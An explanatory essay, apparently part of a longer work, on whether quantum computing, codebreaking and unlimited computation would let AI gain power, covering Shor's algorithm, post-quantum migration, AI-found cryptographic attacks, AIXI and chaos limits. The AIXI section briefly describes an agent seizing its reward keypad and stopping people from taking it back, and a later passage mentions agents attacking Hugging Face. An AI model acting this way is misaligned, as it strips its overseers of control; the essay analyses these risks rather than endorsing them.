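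The physical limits on computation don't look like much of an obstacle either. One of them, Bremermann's limit, allows roughly $10^{50}$ bits per second for each kilogram of matter. Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs $10^{16}$ calculations per second. The units don't quite match and no engineer will get anywhere near the limit, but it is more than thirty powers of ten above the estimate for the brain, which leaves plenty of room for something smarter.

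Quantum computers cannot perform hypercomputation, but this is poor evidence for or against their producing superintelligence. If superintelligence doesn't need hypercomputation, developers might build it on ordinary chips and have no use for quantum ones.

Grabowska and Gunia's account of quantum computing is also loose in places. They write that before Shor, no machine could factor integers in finite time. But a person can factor any whole number by hand by trying one divisor after another, although this takes too long for large numbers. They also repeat the claim that a single qubit can in theory store an infinite amount of information because its two amplitudes can take infinitely many values.

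The amplitudes can encode endless digits, but nobody could read them out, so calling the digits "stored" is misleading. Holevo's theorem, which Grabowska and Gunia cite later, shows that measuring $n$ qubits can give at most $n$ bits of ordinary information.

Their statement that adding qubits makes computing power grow exponentially has a similar flaw. The number of amplitudes grows exponentially, but that alone doesn't make a computer more powerful. A full description of a hundred coins that influence each other's falls may also take $2^{100}$ probabilities, and the coins are not a powerful computer. Extra qubits bring an exponential advantage only when an algorithm can use interference to produce a useful answer.

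Some people hope that quantum hardware will give computers a mind rather than more speed. Spiropulu and Neven suggest that quantum processes may give rise to consciousness and free will, in which case today's AI would lack both. Their evidence is early, unpublished data in which some isotopes of xenon seem to be stronger anaesthetics than others. Confirming this would be interesting, but it would still leave us a long way from building a conscious computer.

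### Would it speed up AI?

The physicist Chad Orzel advises people to stop listening to anyone who says that quantum computing is the key to AI. Orzel (2025), in *Quantum Is Not the Answer to AI*, explains that quantum computers speed up only a narrow class of calculations, whereas current AI is slow because it performs a huge number of ordinary calculations on vast amounts of text. A quantum computer could run the same calculations, but each step would take far longer than on a graphics chip.

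Orzel grants that there is a slightly better reason for connecting AI and quantum computing, which is that AI models and quantum mechanics both consist mostly of linear algebra. Quantum algorithms exist for some linear algebra problems, and one that solves systems of linear equations can be exponentially faster, in the size of the system, than known classical methods. But he doubts that AI uses the right kind of linear algebra.

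Spiropulu and Neven argue the opposite, and predict that AI will have become "Quantum AI" by the time it is a hundred years old. Both have a stake in this, since Neven leads Google's Quantum AI laboratory and Spiropulu co-founded a quantum networking company, but they are fairly open about the obstacles.

Their boldest example is a proposed quantum algorithm for training certain neural networks. They estimate that ordinary training takes about $t \cdot n^2$ steps, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $t$ is the number of passes through them, assuming the network's size grows in proportion to the data. The quantum algorithm would need about $n + t\log n$ steps. For a trillion examples and ten passes, this would in theory reduce the number of steps from $10^{25}$ to about $10^{12}$, a factor of ten trillion.

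The saving depends on quantum random access memory (QRAM), a device that would let a quantum computer read many stored items in superposition. Spiropulu and Neven call large-scale QRAM "still aspirational" and say it is not yet known how to build an error-corrected version with an acceptable amount of resources. Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026) write in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* that the ordinary processors needed to keep such a memory running could often solve the task directly.

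Getting results out is also a problem. Forty qubits have about a trillion amplitudes, but by Holevo's theorem a measurement yields at most 40 bits. An algorithm that leaves a trillion numbers in the amplitudes is useful for a question with a short answer, such as whether a film review is positive. Copying all the numbers into an ordinary computer would require preparing and measuring the state repeatedly, which could eliminate the advantage.

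Several promised speed-ups have also shrunk because researchers found better algorithms for classical computers. *Universality of Many-body Projected Ensemble for Learning Quantum Data Distribution* (2026) lists recommendation systems and principal component analysis, a standard way of summarizing data, among the tasks that classical methods now do about as well under comparable conditions. *Quantum Deep Learning* (2026) therefore recommends testing any claimed advantage against the strongest classical algorithm with the same access to the data. This seems fair, since a quantum program given preloaded data can easily beat a classical one that has to load its own.

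Other researchers avoid exact algorithms and train quantum circuits by trial and error, much as developers train neural networks. They often run into barren plateaus, where changing any setting of the circuit makes almost no difference to the error, so the training program can't determine how to adjust the settings. Some designs provably avoid this, but according to *Research progress on quantum neural networks and quantum machine learning* (2026), the property that makes them trainable may also let an ordinary computer simulate them. The known exceptions are artificial constructions with no practical use in machine learning, and nobody has proved that the trade-off holds in general.

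### A small machine with a very long stream of data

The strongest recent result avoids the loading problem. Zhao, Neven and colleagues feed the data to the quantum computer one item at a time. The computer makes a tiny change to its quantum state for each item, then discards the item, so it never stores the data set.

Suppose that 1,000 items each have a label of 0 or 1, and that the computer receives 100,000 random samples. Each time an item labelled 1 turns up, the computer rotates the phase of that item's amplitude by 1.8 degrees. Each item turns up about 100 times, so the rotations for an item labelled 1 add up to about 180 degrees, which reverses the sign of its amplitude. The amplitudes of items labelled 0 don't change. Algorithms such as Grover's need this kind of step, and the computer has carried it out without any QRAM. The method requires many samples, and an algorithm that uses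 ten times as many of these steps needs about a hundred times as many samples for the same overall accuracy.

Zhao and colleagues prove that a small quantum computer can use this method to sort data into classes, reduce their dimensions and solve certain linear systems, provided the data meet some conditions. An ordinary computer would need exponentially more memory to do the same with a similar number of samples. The proof does not depend on nobody having found a better classical algorithm, as the case for a quantum advantage in factoring does, and it would hold even if quantum computers were no faster than ordinary ones at anything.

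They also estimated that fewer than 60 logical qubits, each a reliable qubit encoded in many error-prone physical ones, could do the work of ordinary memories ten thousand to a million times larger in analyzing film reviews and data on gene activity in single cells. No quantum computer has run these tests. The researchers used an ordinary computer to estimate the quantum computer's performance, relying partly on their own mathematical guarantees. They compared it with general-purpose classical methods, and a classical method tailored to film reviews might have needed less memory.

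The philosopher of physics Amit Hagar describes the result as memory compression rather than a speed-up. Zhao and colleagues largely agree for cases where an ordinary computer has enough memory to hold the data. Such a computer would take about as long as the quantum computer and might well finish first, because its basic operations are faster. The advantage therefore matters most when there is too much data to store, as at a particle collider, where scientists discard most of it.

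Quantum Frontiers' *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI*, a blog post by the lead author, says that 300 logical qubits could outperform an ordinary computer built from every atom in the observable universe, but that observing this advantage would take data sets and processing times on the same scale. The post cautions that the results do not yet imply an immediate use for large language models. A company that trains such models already has enough memory to store its text, so it mostly needs more speed.

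A quantum computer's most plausible contribution to AI may be indirect. Spiropulu and Neven compare it to a laboratory that can run otherwise impossible experiments and produce training data for ordinary AI models. They note that scientists took fifty years to assemble the collection of protein structures behind AI's success at predicting how proteins fold.

They cite an experiment in which Google's Willow processor calculated how information spreads through a quantum system, and they call the algorithm it used the first AI-relevant one with which a quantum computer outperformed supercomputers. In related work with Berkeley researchers, Google's team showed that such calculations can reveal details of the shape of small organic molecules. Orzel noted that many people in the field were sceptical about the importance of Google's 2025 announcement, and small molecules are much easier to analyse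 than proteins. Neither experiment trained a large AI model. If the method scales up, an AI model could learn more chemistry than today's data allow, and its users might design better drugs and materials, though people would still have to make and test them.

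## How much power would breaking the world's encryption give?

Codebreaking is the clearest case of a purely mathematical ability having strategic value. Most of a quantum computer's results would be useful only after someone used them to make a drug or a material, but a secret key is useful as soon as the computer finds it. Someone with the key can read private messages and can also forge instructions that other computers will accept.

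### Keys that anyone may see

Two people who have never met can't easily agree on a secret key, because an eavesdropper might copy it on the way. Public-key cryptography avoids this with a pair of keys. The owner publishes one and keeps the other private, and only the private key can decrypt messages encrypted with the public one.

RSA, the best-known system, makes the key pair from two prime numbers. In a toy version with 3 and 11, the owner publishes the product, 33, and the exponent 3. To send the number 4, a sender calculates $4^3 = 64$, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The owner raises 31 to the private exponent, 7, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4. The exponent 7 works because $3 \times 7$ is one more than $(3-1)(11-1) = 20$, so anyone who can factor 33 can work out the private exponent. RSA-2048 uses a product of about 617 digits.

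The same keys also produce digital signatures. To sign the number 4, the owner raises it to the power 7 and publishes the remainder, 16. Anyone can then check that $16^3$ leaves a remainder of 4. Phones use signatures to check that an update comes from the manufacturer, and browsers use them to check that they have reached the right bank. Elliptic-curve cryptography does the same jobs with shorter keys, usually 256 bits, and relies on a different problem, the discrete logarithm.

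Most programs use public keys only to agree on an ordinary secret key, which then encrypts the message. Grover's search gives an attacker little help in finding that secret key, but an attacker who breaks the public-key step can recover the key directly.

### Factoring 15

Peter Shor's algorithm of 1994 breaks both systems. To factor 15, the user picks a smaller number that shares no factor with it, such as 2, and divides the powers of 2 by 15. The remainders are 1, 2, 4, 8, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so the sequence has a period of 4. That means 15 divides $2^4 - 1$, which splits into two parts:

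$$2^4 - 1 = (2^2 - 1)(2^2 + 1) = 3 \times 5.$$

If the powers of $a$ modulo $N$ repeat with an even period $r$, then $N$ divides $(a^{r/2}-1)(a^{r/2}+1)$. An ordinary computer can quickly find the greatest common divisor of $N$ and each bracket, which is usually a factor other than 1 or $N$. If neither result is useful, the user tries another $a$. For example, when $N = 15$, the powers of 14 have a period of 2, and the brackets are 13 and 15, which give only the factors 1 and 15.

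For a 617-digit number, the period can have hundreds of digits, so nobody could write out the sequence. A quantum computer can find the period without doing so. In the small example, it puts the exponents 0 to 15 into superposition and calculates the remainder for each. If it then measures the remainder and gets 4, only the exponents 2, 6, 10 and 14 are left. Measuring the exponent now would give one of these at random and reveal nothing about their spacing.

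The computer instead applies an operation called the quantum Fourier transform. The amplitude of each possible result $y$ is then the sum of four contributions of equal size, one from each exponent. We can draw these as arrows, each turned $4y/16$ of a circle from the one before. For $y = 1$, the arrows are a quarter turn apart, so opposite arrows cancel. For $y = 4$, each arrow is a full turn from the one before, so they all point the same way and add up.

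The only possible results are 0, 4, 8 and 12, each with probability 1/4. Dividing 4 or 12 by 16 gives 1/4 or 3/4, and the denominator, 4, is the period. A result of 8 gives 1/2, which wrongly suggests a period of 2, but a quick check catches the mistake. A result of 0 doesn't reveal the period. The run therefore succeeds half the time, and otherwise the user repeats it.

### How large a machine would it take?

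As of October 2025, the largest number a quantum computer had factored "without cheating" was 15, according to Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025). Errors are the main obstacle to factoring larger numbers. Factoring an RSA-2048 number takes billions of error-free operations, but a machine without error correction can manage only thousands, according to *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026). Error correction builds each logical qubit from many physical ones, so any estimate of the machine's size depends on how good its physical qubits are.

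Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated in 2019 that 20 million physical qubits could factor a 2048-bit RSA key in eight hours. They assumed superconducting qubits on a flat grid, with about one error per thousand operations. In 2025, Gidney kept those assumptions and reduced the number to under a million, but the run would take up to a week. His design replaces arithmetic on very long numbers with arithmetic on their remainders after division by thousands of small primes (Li, Wang and colleagues, *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis*, 2026).

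Several companies published smaller estimates in 2026. The start-up Iceberg Quantum assumed denser error-correcting codes, which need connections between distant qubits. Google studied the 256-bit elliptic curve that protects Bitcoin. Oratomic, a start-up with roots at Caltech, based its estimate on atoms that lasers can hold and move. Pappalardo and most of his co-authors work for Alice & Bob, a French company that builds "cat qubits", superconducting qubits designed to suppress one of the two main types of error.

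| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Run time | Hardware assumed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | Superconducting grid, 0.1% errors |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | under 1 million | under a week | Superconducting grid, 0.1% errors |
| Iceberg Quantum, 2026 | RSA-2048 | under 100,000 | about a month | 0.1% errors, distant connections |
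| Google, 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | under 500,000 | minutes | Superconducting grid, 0.1% errors |
| Oratomic, 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | about 26,000 | a few days | Movable atoms |
| Pappalardo and colleagues | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | Cat qubits, almost no bit flips |
| Pappalardo and colleagues | 256-bit elliptic curve | about 29,600 | about an hour | Cat qubits, almost no bit flips |

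The Alice & Bob estimate depends heavily on its assumption about bit flips, errors that turn a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. The RSA calculation requires cat qubits that go about a hundred years without one. Pappalardo and colleagues concede that even two months would be far beyond anything measured so far. They estimate that if a bit flip happened about once an hour, extra protection would raise the requirement to about 45,000 qubits. Their elliptic-curve figure is rougher because they worked out the full physical layout only for RSA.

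No machine now in service comes close to meeting the requirements in any row of the table. Google's Willow processor has 105 qubits. Caltech physicists have held about 6,100 atoms in a single array, but holding atoms is much easier than running billions of reliable operations on them.

It would still be a mistake to wait for quantum computers to factor 21, then 35, and so on. Cloudflare argues that, even by conservative estimates, they will break RSA-2048 less than three years after they beat ordinary computers at factoring. The designs are also improving quickly. By Pappalardo and colleagues' count, the number of qubits needed multiplied by the running time has fallen by a factor of about 100,000 in fifteen years.

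Some of the latest improvement came from Li and colleagues, who used language models to search for better circuits. Their circuit needs an expected total of just under a billion Toffoli gates, the three-qubit operations that account for most of the computing resources required. The best version of Gidney's design in their comparison needed about 4.5 billion. Their circuit uses more logical qubits, 2,433 compared with roughly 1,700, and they had to write separate checks for errors too rare for random testing to catch.

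### What would an attacker get?

Shor's algorithm breaks one key at a time, so a working quantum computer could not decrypt everything at once. The Alice & Bob machine would take 3.14 days to break an RSA key and about an hour to break an elliptic-curve key. In a year, it could break about 116 RSA keys or 8,500 elliptic-curve keys. Many web connections create a new key for every session, so even a government with several machines would have to choose its targets.

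Whoever broke the world's encryption could begin by reading old messages. An intelligence agency can copy encrypted traffic today and keep it until a machine exists that can decrypt it, a practice security experts call "harvest now, decrypt later". After ten years, any passwords in that traffic may be worthless, but exposing an informant's name may still get someone killed.

Forged digital signatures are probably more dangerous than stolen secrets. An attacker with a software company's signing key could make a malicious update look genuine to every computer that trusts the company, but would still have to deliver it. The security company Palo Alto Networks warns that attackers could impersonate trusted services and forge the certificates that identify websites, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic's findings leave digital identity's post-quantum transition on track*.

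Some cryptocurrency would be vulnerable too, because anyone who can produce the right elliptic-curve signature can spend a bitcoin. Coins whose public keys are visible on the shared ledger would be the easiest to steal. Profiting from the theft would be harder, since the price would probably collapse once people understood what was happening, and users might agree to change the currency's rules.

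Shor's algorithm would leave much out of reach, including paper files, computers with no outside connection, and messages protected with newer codes. Spies and criminals already have easier methods, too. One expert quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* said that attackers rarely target the cryptography itself, even when it is bad, and instead attack its implementation.

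A forged order would not guarantee obedience either. It might send one convoy the wrong way, but officers who received strange orders would start phoning each other. Once the deception was known, the attacker would need people or machines that kept obeying anyway.

### Midway and Crete

The best historical test of how much power codebreaking gives is the Second World War, when the Allies broke important enemy codes. In 1942, American codebreakers learned that Japan planned to attack a place it called "AF". They suspected that AF was Midway, so they had the garrison there report by radio that its water plant had broken down, and soon read a Japanese message saying that AF was short of water. Admiral Chester Nimitz positioned three aircraft carriers to meet the attack, and their aircraft sank four Japanese carriers. Nimitz knew where to send his carriers because of the decoded messages, but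 he still needed the carriers to win the battle.

A year earlier, decoded German messages had warned the Allied commander on Crete, Bernard Freyberg, of an attack from the air, but the Germans still captured the island in less than two weeks. Freyberg's troops were short of aircraft, heavy weapons and radios. Historians still debate whether he also misread the warnings and worried too much about a sea landing.

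Codebreakers can also lose their access suddenly. When the German navy added a fourth rotor to the Enigma machines on its Atlantic submarines in February 1942, British codebreakers could not read the submarines' messages for about ten months. To avoid provoking such changes, the Allies often sent a reconnaissance aircraft to "discover" a convoy they already knew about from decoded messages.

Harry Hinsley, an official historian who had worked at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, judged that its work shortened the Second World War by at least two years. If he was right, the effect was enormous, but it depended on Allied armies, factories and fleets. A neutral country with the same decoded messages would have gained information without the military means to act on it.

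The comparison understates one modern danger. Machines now accept software updates that carry a valid digital signature, so a forged update could switch off a power station without a soldier or clerk having to carry out an order. An attacker could cause great disruption this way but would find it harder to keep control, because the owners could disconnect their equipment, replace the keys and install clean software by hand.

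### Replacing the codes

The defence against Shor's algorithm is to stop using RSA and elliptic curves. In August 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published three standards for post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers and is designed to resist attacks by quantum ones. FedScoop's *NIST releases three encryption standards to prepare for future quantum attacks* explains that ML-KEM lets two parties establish a shared key, ML-DSA provides signatures, and SLH-DSA provides backup signatures based on different mathematics.

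By October 2025, more than half of the human web traffic that Cloudflare handled used post-quantum encryption. This protects new messages from later decryption, but not messages that somebody copied before the change. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the problem as a simple inequality:

$$x + y > z$$

Here $x$ is the number of years the data must stay secret, $y$ is the number of years until the new codes are in place, and $z$ is the number of years until an attacker has a suitable quantum computer. If a hospital must protect records for 30 years and needs five years to change its systems, its records are already at risk from a quantum computer that arrives in 15 years.

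An American executive order of June 2026 requires the most important federal systems to use post-quantum key exchange by the end of 2030 and post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. A related memo sets 2035 as the target for the rest, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. British authorities want planning finished by 2028, the most urgent systems moved by 2031 and everything else by 2035. Replacement is slow partly because many devices and applications contain their own cryptography, so organisations have to update them separately.

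### What Claude found

Nobody has proved that the new codes are safe, and AI models have begun to find weaknesses in codes. In July 2026, Anthropic described an attack on HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that was a candidate in NIST's search for additional signature standards. An Anthropic researcher had developed the attack with the model Claude Mythos Preview. According to The Hacker News' *claude ai just cracked post quantum* (2026), HAWK's designers confirmed that the attack roughly halved the size of the lattice problem an attacker would repeatedly have to solve, and they withdrew the scheme. The computation needed to solve such problems grows exponentially with their size, so the halving seriously reduced HAWK's security.

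Mythos also improved an attack on a weakened form of AES-128, the most common way to encrypt messages with a shared key. AES-128 scrambles its input in ten rounds, and the attack works on a version with seven. According to *notes on the anthropic cryptographic blogpost*, the attack is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones, and developing it took the model about a week and $100,000 of computing, with little human help. The full cipher is still secure.

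In late November, rumours spread that an AI company had broken RSA-2048. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) traces them to a blog comment by Aaronson, which he later struck through, and to an app developer's post that Elon Musk amplified. On November 30, Anthropic published four papers containing results by an unreleased Claude model, but none of the papers concerned RSA.

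The main paper describes a quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Both depend on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One of these problems, learning with errors, is to find secret numbers from equations whose published answers are all slightly wrong. If the answers were exact, school algebra would be enough. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use "structured" lattices, in which the equations follow a repeating pattern. The pattern saves space and time but makes these lattices more vulnerable than unstructured ones.

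The new algorithm is faster asymptotically, meaning once the problem is large enough, but such a method can be useless at practical sizes. Suppose that an old attack on a problem of size $n$ takes $2^{n/4}$ steps and a new one takes $2^{(\log_2 n)^3}$.

| Size $n$ | Old attack | New attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 256 | $2^{64}$ steps | $2^{512}$ steps |
| 65,536 | $2^{16{,}384}$ steps | $2^{4{,}096}$ steps |

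The new attack wins by a huge margin at the larger size, and loses by a huge margin at the smaller one.

Claude's algorithm has the same weakness. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, found that even $2^{1000}$ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, according to IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026). By comparison, Li and colleagues' circuit for breaking RSA-2048 needs about $2^{30}$ Toffoli gates. The algorithm gains its advantage as the structured blocks grow, but both standards fix the block size at 256 and increase security by adding blocks.

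So nobody can use the result to read a message or forge a signature. It doesn't affect SLH-DSA, which doesn't use lattices, and the other three papers increased Anthropic's confidence in unstructured lattices. But the company has less long-term confidence in structured ones, and the review group expects somebody to improve the attack soon. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that Anthropic also published computer-checked proofs of the main claims. These proofs help show that the mathematics is right, but not that it threatens any system in use.

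*A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026) credits its main result to OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 Sol, which found it in conversation with the author. The vector dihedral coset problem is closely connected to learning with errors, but the algorithm needs far more quantum states than the known conversion between the two problems supplies, so it isn't an attack on standard lattice codes either.

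Two days after Anthropic's release, the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. DT Next's *American tech giants release rare joint statement* quotes the agency as saying that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agency added in a joint statement with two others that these advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) notes that the agencies did not name the systems. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the agencies meant only the published results.

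Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, told Nolan (*'This isn't over'*, 2026) that AI may force an overhaul of internet encryption before quantum computers do. No published method factors large numbers quickly on ordinary computers, but if an AI model found one, attackers could use it without waiting for a quantum computer.

The review group recommends ML-KEM despite the theoretical weakness just found in the mathematics behind it, because breaking RSA and elliptic curves would take a much smaller quantum computer than the new attack needs. It also recommends combining codes based on different mathematics, so that an attacker would have to break all of them, and building systems that let their owners replace a broken code quickly.

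## What could a machine achieve with unlimited computing power?

The known attacks on modern codes fail because they take too many steps. A computer that could run any finite number of steps instantly could break RSA, elliptic-curve codes and the new lattice codes by trying every possible key. It could also play perfect chess and solve any NP-complete problem.

A machine with unlimited computing power still couldn't read a message encrypted with a one-time pad, which is a random key that is as long as the message and used only once. Suppose a spy sends six encrypted letters. Whatever those letters are, one key turns them into ATTACK, another turns them into DEFEND, and both keys are equally likely. Trying every key produces every possible six-letter text, with nothing to show which is right. The spy's contact, who has the pad, can decrypt the message with a pencil, but the machine lacks the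 key and can't work it out with more computation.

### AIXI

The best-known formal description of an agent with unlimited computing power is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) treats AIXI as the theoretical upper limit of machine intelligence. Hutter co-wrote the paper, and most of his co-authors work at Google DeepMind.

At every step the agent takes an action $a$, then receives an observation $o$ and a reward $r$, which is a number. At step $k$, AIXI chooses

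$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \big[r_k + \cdots + r_m\big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a program that might explain the world, and $U$ is a universal computer that runs it. The condition under the last sum keeps only the programs that would output exactly these observations and rewards in response to the agent's actions. A program's length in bits is $\ell(q)$, and each extra bit halves its weight, so simpler explanations count for more. The square brackets contain the sum of the rewards from now until the last step, $m$. The other sums average over what might happen next, and each "max" picks the best action given what the agent would have seen by then.

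Suppose an agent has two buttons, and only two programs fit everything it has seen. They are 10 and 13 bits long, so their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/8,192, which makes the shorter one eight times as likely. In both programs, the left button always gives a reward of 1. The right button gives no reward in the shorter program and always gives 3 in the longer one.

If the agent has one press left, the left button is better, since the right one pays only 1/3 on average. With ten presses left, pressing left every time earns 10. If the agent tries the right button once, it has a 1/9 chance of finding that it pays, and can then earn 30 in total. Otherwise it goes back to the left button and earns 9. The average is

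$$\tfrac{1}{9}(30) + \tfrac{8}{9}(9) \approx 11.3,$$

so the agent tries the right button. The same sum favours trying it whenever more than four presses remain. Nobody has to program any curiosity into AIXI, because it explores when exploring is likely to pay.

No other agent gets more reward than AIXI on average across all computable worlds, if simpler worlds are given more weight, as in the formula. But AIXI isn't the best agent in every world. A program written for chess may play it better, at least until AIXI has seen enough games.

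Nobody can run AIXI, because the last sum covers infinitely many programs, and some of them run forever without producing their next output. Calculating the sum exactly requires knowing which ones. This is a form of the halting problem, which Turing proved no general method can solve. The imagined computer doesn't help, because a program still running after a trillion steps might finish on the next one, so the user can't tell how many steps to ask for. A computer that could always identify the programs that never finish would be performing hypercomputation.

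Limiting the length and running time of the programs makes AIXI computable. There are about $2 \times 10^{301}$ programs of up to 1,000 bits to check, and each further bit doubles the number. Only the imagined computer could check that many. So far, the formula has had little influence on practical AI.

### What the formula takes from outside

Computing power can't supply AIXI's available actions $a$, observations $o$ or rewards $r$. Suppose its only action is to print a map that nobody looks at. AIXI has no other action to choose, so it might understand its data perfectly and still change nothing.

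AIXI also needs something to observe. If its camera shows only a blank wall, programs that make the same predictions about the wall but different predictions about everything else keep the same relative weights forever. Someone also has to supply the reward. If the reward comes from a keypad on a desk, the best plan may be to take control of the keypad and stop people from taking it back. AIXI could therefore be very dangerous, but only if it had many possible actions.

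AIXI also can't represent itself as a part of the world that somebody could switch off, because it is uncomputable and so isn't among the programs it considers. Genewein and colleagues mention a 2025 extension of the theory meant to fix this.

Unlimited computing power would also remove one motive for taking over the world. Minsky's imagined machine turned the planet into computers to prove a conjecture, but with unlimited computing power it could check every possible proof in order of length and would find one if it existed. The search would never end, however, if the conjecture could be neither proved nor disproved. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that such statements exist for any consistent set of axioms that a program can list and that covers ordinary arithmetic.

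Limits such as undecidability seem unlikely to protect anybody, since winning a war doesn't require settling undecidable statements. They could matter between two machines, though. Suppose one machine predicts whether its opponent will attack on the left or the right, and the opponent runs the same program and does the opposite of what it predicts, so the prediction is always wrong. People couldn't run such a program, but they could get some of the same protection by tossing a coin to choose a side.

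### A thousand times the precision for ten more doublings

In 1814, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force and position in nature and could therefore calculate the whole future. Heninger and Johnson, in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, answer him with chaos theory. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a measurement starts at $\delta_0$ and doubles every $d$ days, then after $t$ days it is

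$$\delta(t) = \delta_0 \, 2^{t/d}.$$

The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size $\Delta$, which happens after

$$T = d \log_2 \frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}.$$

Making the first measurement a thousand times more precise adds $d \log_2 1000$, or about $9.97d$. Each thousandfold improvement therefore buys only about ten more doubling times. If errors double every day and a forecaster can tolerate an error of one degree, the forecast lasts as follows:

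| Error at the start | Useful forecast |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 degrees | 3.3 days |
| 0.0001 degrees | 13.3 days |
| 0.0000001 degrees | 23.3 days |
| 0.0000000001 degrees | 33.2 days |

A weather service with unlimited computing power could divide the air into tiny boxes and remove the errors from rough calculation, but measurement errors would remain, because precise measurements have to come from thermometers and satellites. Errors may grow faster in the real atmosphere than in the table, since errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large storms. According to Heninger and Johnson, simulations do worse than historical averages after about ten days. They note that forecasts seem to have improved linearly, and guess that this took exponentially more computing.

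Heninger and Johnson think some human behaviour is probably chaotic too, which might make it harder for a superintelligence to control a person precisely over the long term. They admit that nobody knows how far chaos in single neurons affects the whole brain. One of their readers replied that people already manipulate each other all the time. A con artist, for example, doesn't need to predict the victim's thoughts months in advance.

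Another reader objected that intelligence is mostly about steering. A good pinball player can't predict where the ball will be in a minute, but keeps it where the flippers can reach it. The arithmetic supports this. A controller that can correct the error once every doubling time only needs measurements accurate to within half the permitted error, however long the corrections continue. Balancing a broom on one hand works in much the same way, but the broom falls when the hand is removed, and other people can push it. Steering also requires a way to act on the system, and nobody has one for the atmosphere.

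### Does a rival have to predict the future?

The computer scientist Mauro Vallati set out a stronger version of the objection in The Conversation. Solving problems means anticipating what will happen, so an intelligence that grew without limit would have to predict the future accurately. Quantum theory suggests that some events are random. There would therefore be a limit to how well an intelligence could predict events, and so to how intelligent it could become.

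Vallati also replied that the universe might only look random because people don't understand it well enough, and that a superintelligence might discover the "hidden variables" Albert Einstein hoped for. He concluded that nobody can completely rule out a runaway intelligence.

Extra intelligence wouldn't obviously let a machine predict quantum events better than quantum theory does. Experiments have ruled out the kind of hidden-variable theory Einstein probably had in mind, in which nothing can influence distant things instantly. David Bohm's theory has hidden variables and fits the experiments, but in its standard form nobody inside the universe can learn them well enough to make better predictions.

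A different weakness in Vallati's original argument is that randomness in small things often averages out. Nobody can predict when a particular radioactive atom will decay, but in a sample of $10^{20}$ atoms, the number that decay in one half-life is typically half the total, to within about one part in ten billion. This averaging isn't universal, because chaos can magnify tiny random events into large ones, but engineers rely on it constantly.

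More importantly, a rival only needs predictions that are better than its opponents', even if they are inaccurate, or better plans for coping when predictions fail. A casino can't predict a single spin of the roulette wheel, but on a wheel with 37 numbers it wins 19 out of 37 even-money bets on average, and after 10,000 equal bets it is ahead more than 99% of the time. The casino also owns the wheel and has enough money to survive a losing evening, while a machine with a small edge and no money couldn't play at all.

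### Experiments take time

The technology writer Kevin Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium, quotes a scenario in which a new superintelligence works out how proteins fold in a few hours, emails orders to several laboratories, and receives the parts for a tiny machine by courier two days later. Kelly objects that no amount of thinking about existing papers will reveal how cells age, because someone has to do experiments, and cells take days or years to respond. He argues that even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. In *The Thinkism Fallacy*, on the same blog, he adds that clever people overrate intelligence because they credit it with their own success.

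Research on protein folding since then partly supports both sides. AI now replaces much of the laboratory work, but it had to learn from structures scientists had already collected.

Kelly accepts that a superintelligence would speed up science. How much depends on how the work is split between thinking and testing. Suppose a new drug takes four years of thinking and six rounds of tests that last a year each. Unlimited computing power could cut the ten years to six, but it couldn't shorten each round by making patients respond faster. If the machine's choice of experiments also cut the six rounds to two, the drug would take two years.

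Missing data can mislead even a perfect reasoner. Genewein and colleagues think a modern AI model trained only on science from before Newton would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. AIXI's hypotheses would at least include Einstein's theory, because they include every computable theory. But the astronomical records of the time fit Newton's simpler theory about as well, so AIXI would presumably give Newton's theory more weight until somebody measured Mercury's orbit more precisely.

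The objection is weakest for computers, because a hacker who tests a break-in gets a result in milliseconds. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could try something, see it fail and try again within the same minute. If a machine could gain power through software, delays in biology would do little to slow it.

### Limits on real computers

Real computation takes energy and time. In 2000, the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated the maximum speed at which any physical system could compute. A system with energy $E$ can perform at most $2E/\pi\hbar$ operations per second, where $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant. A one-kilogram computer that converted all its matter into energy could perform about $5 \times 10^{50}$ operations per second, which is close to Bremermann's limit, but it would resemble a thermonuclear explosion.

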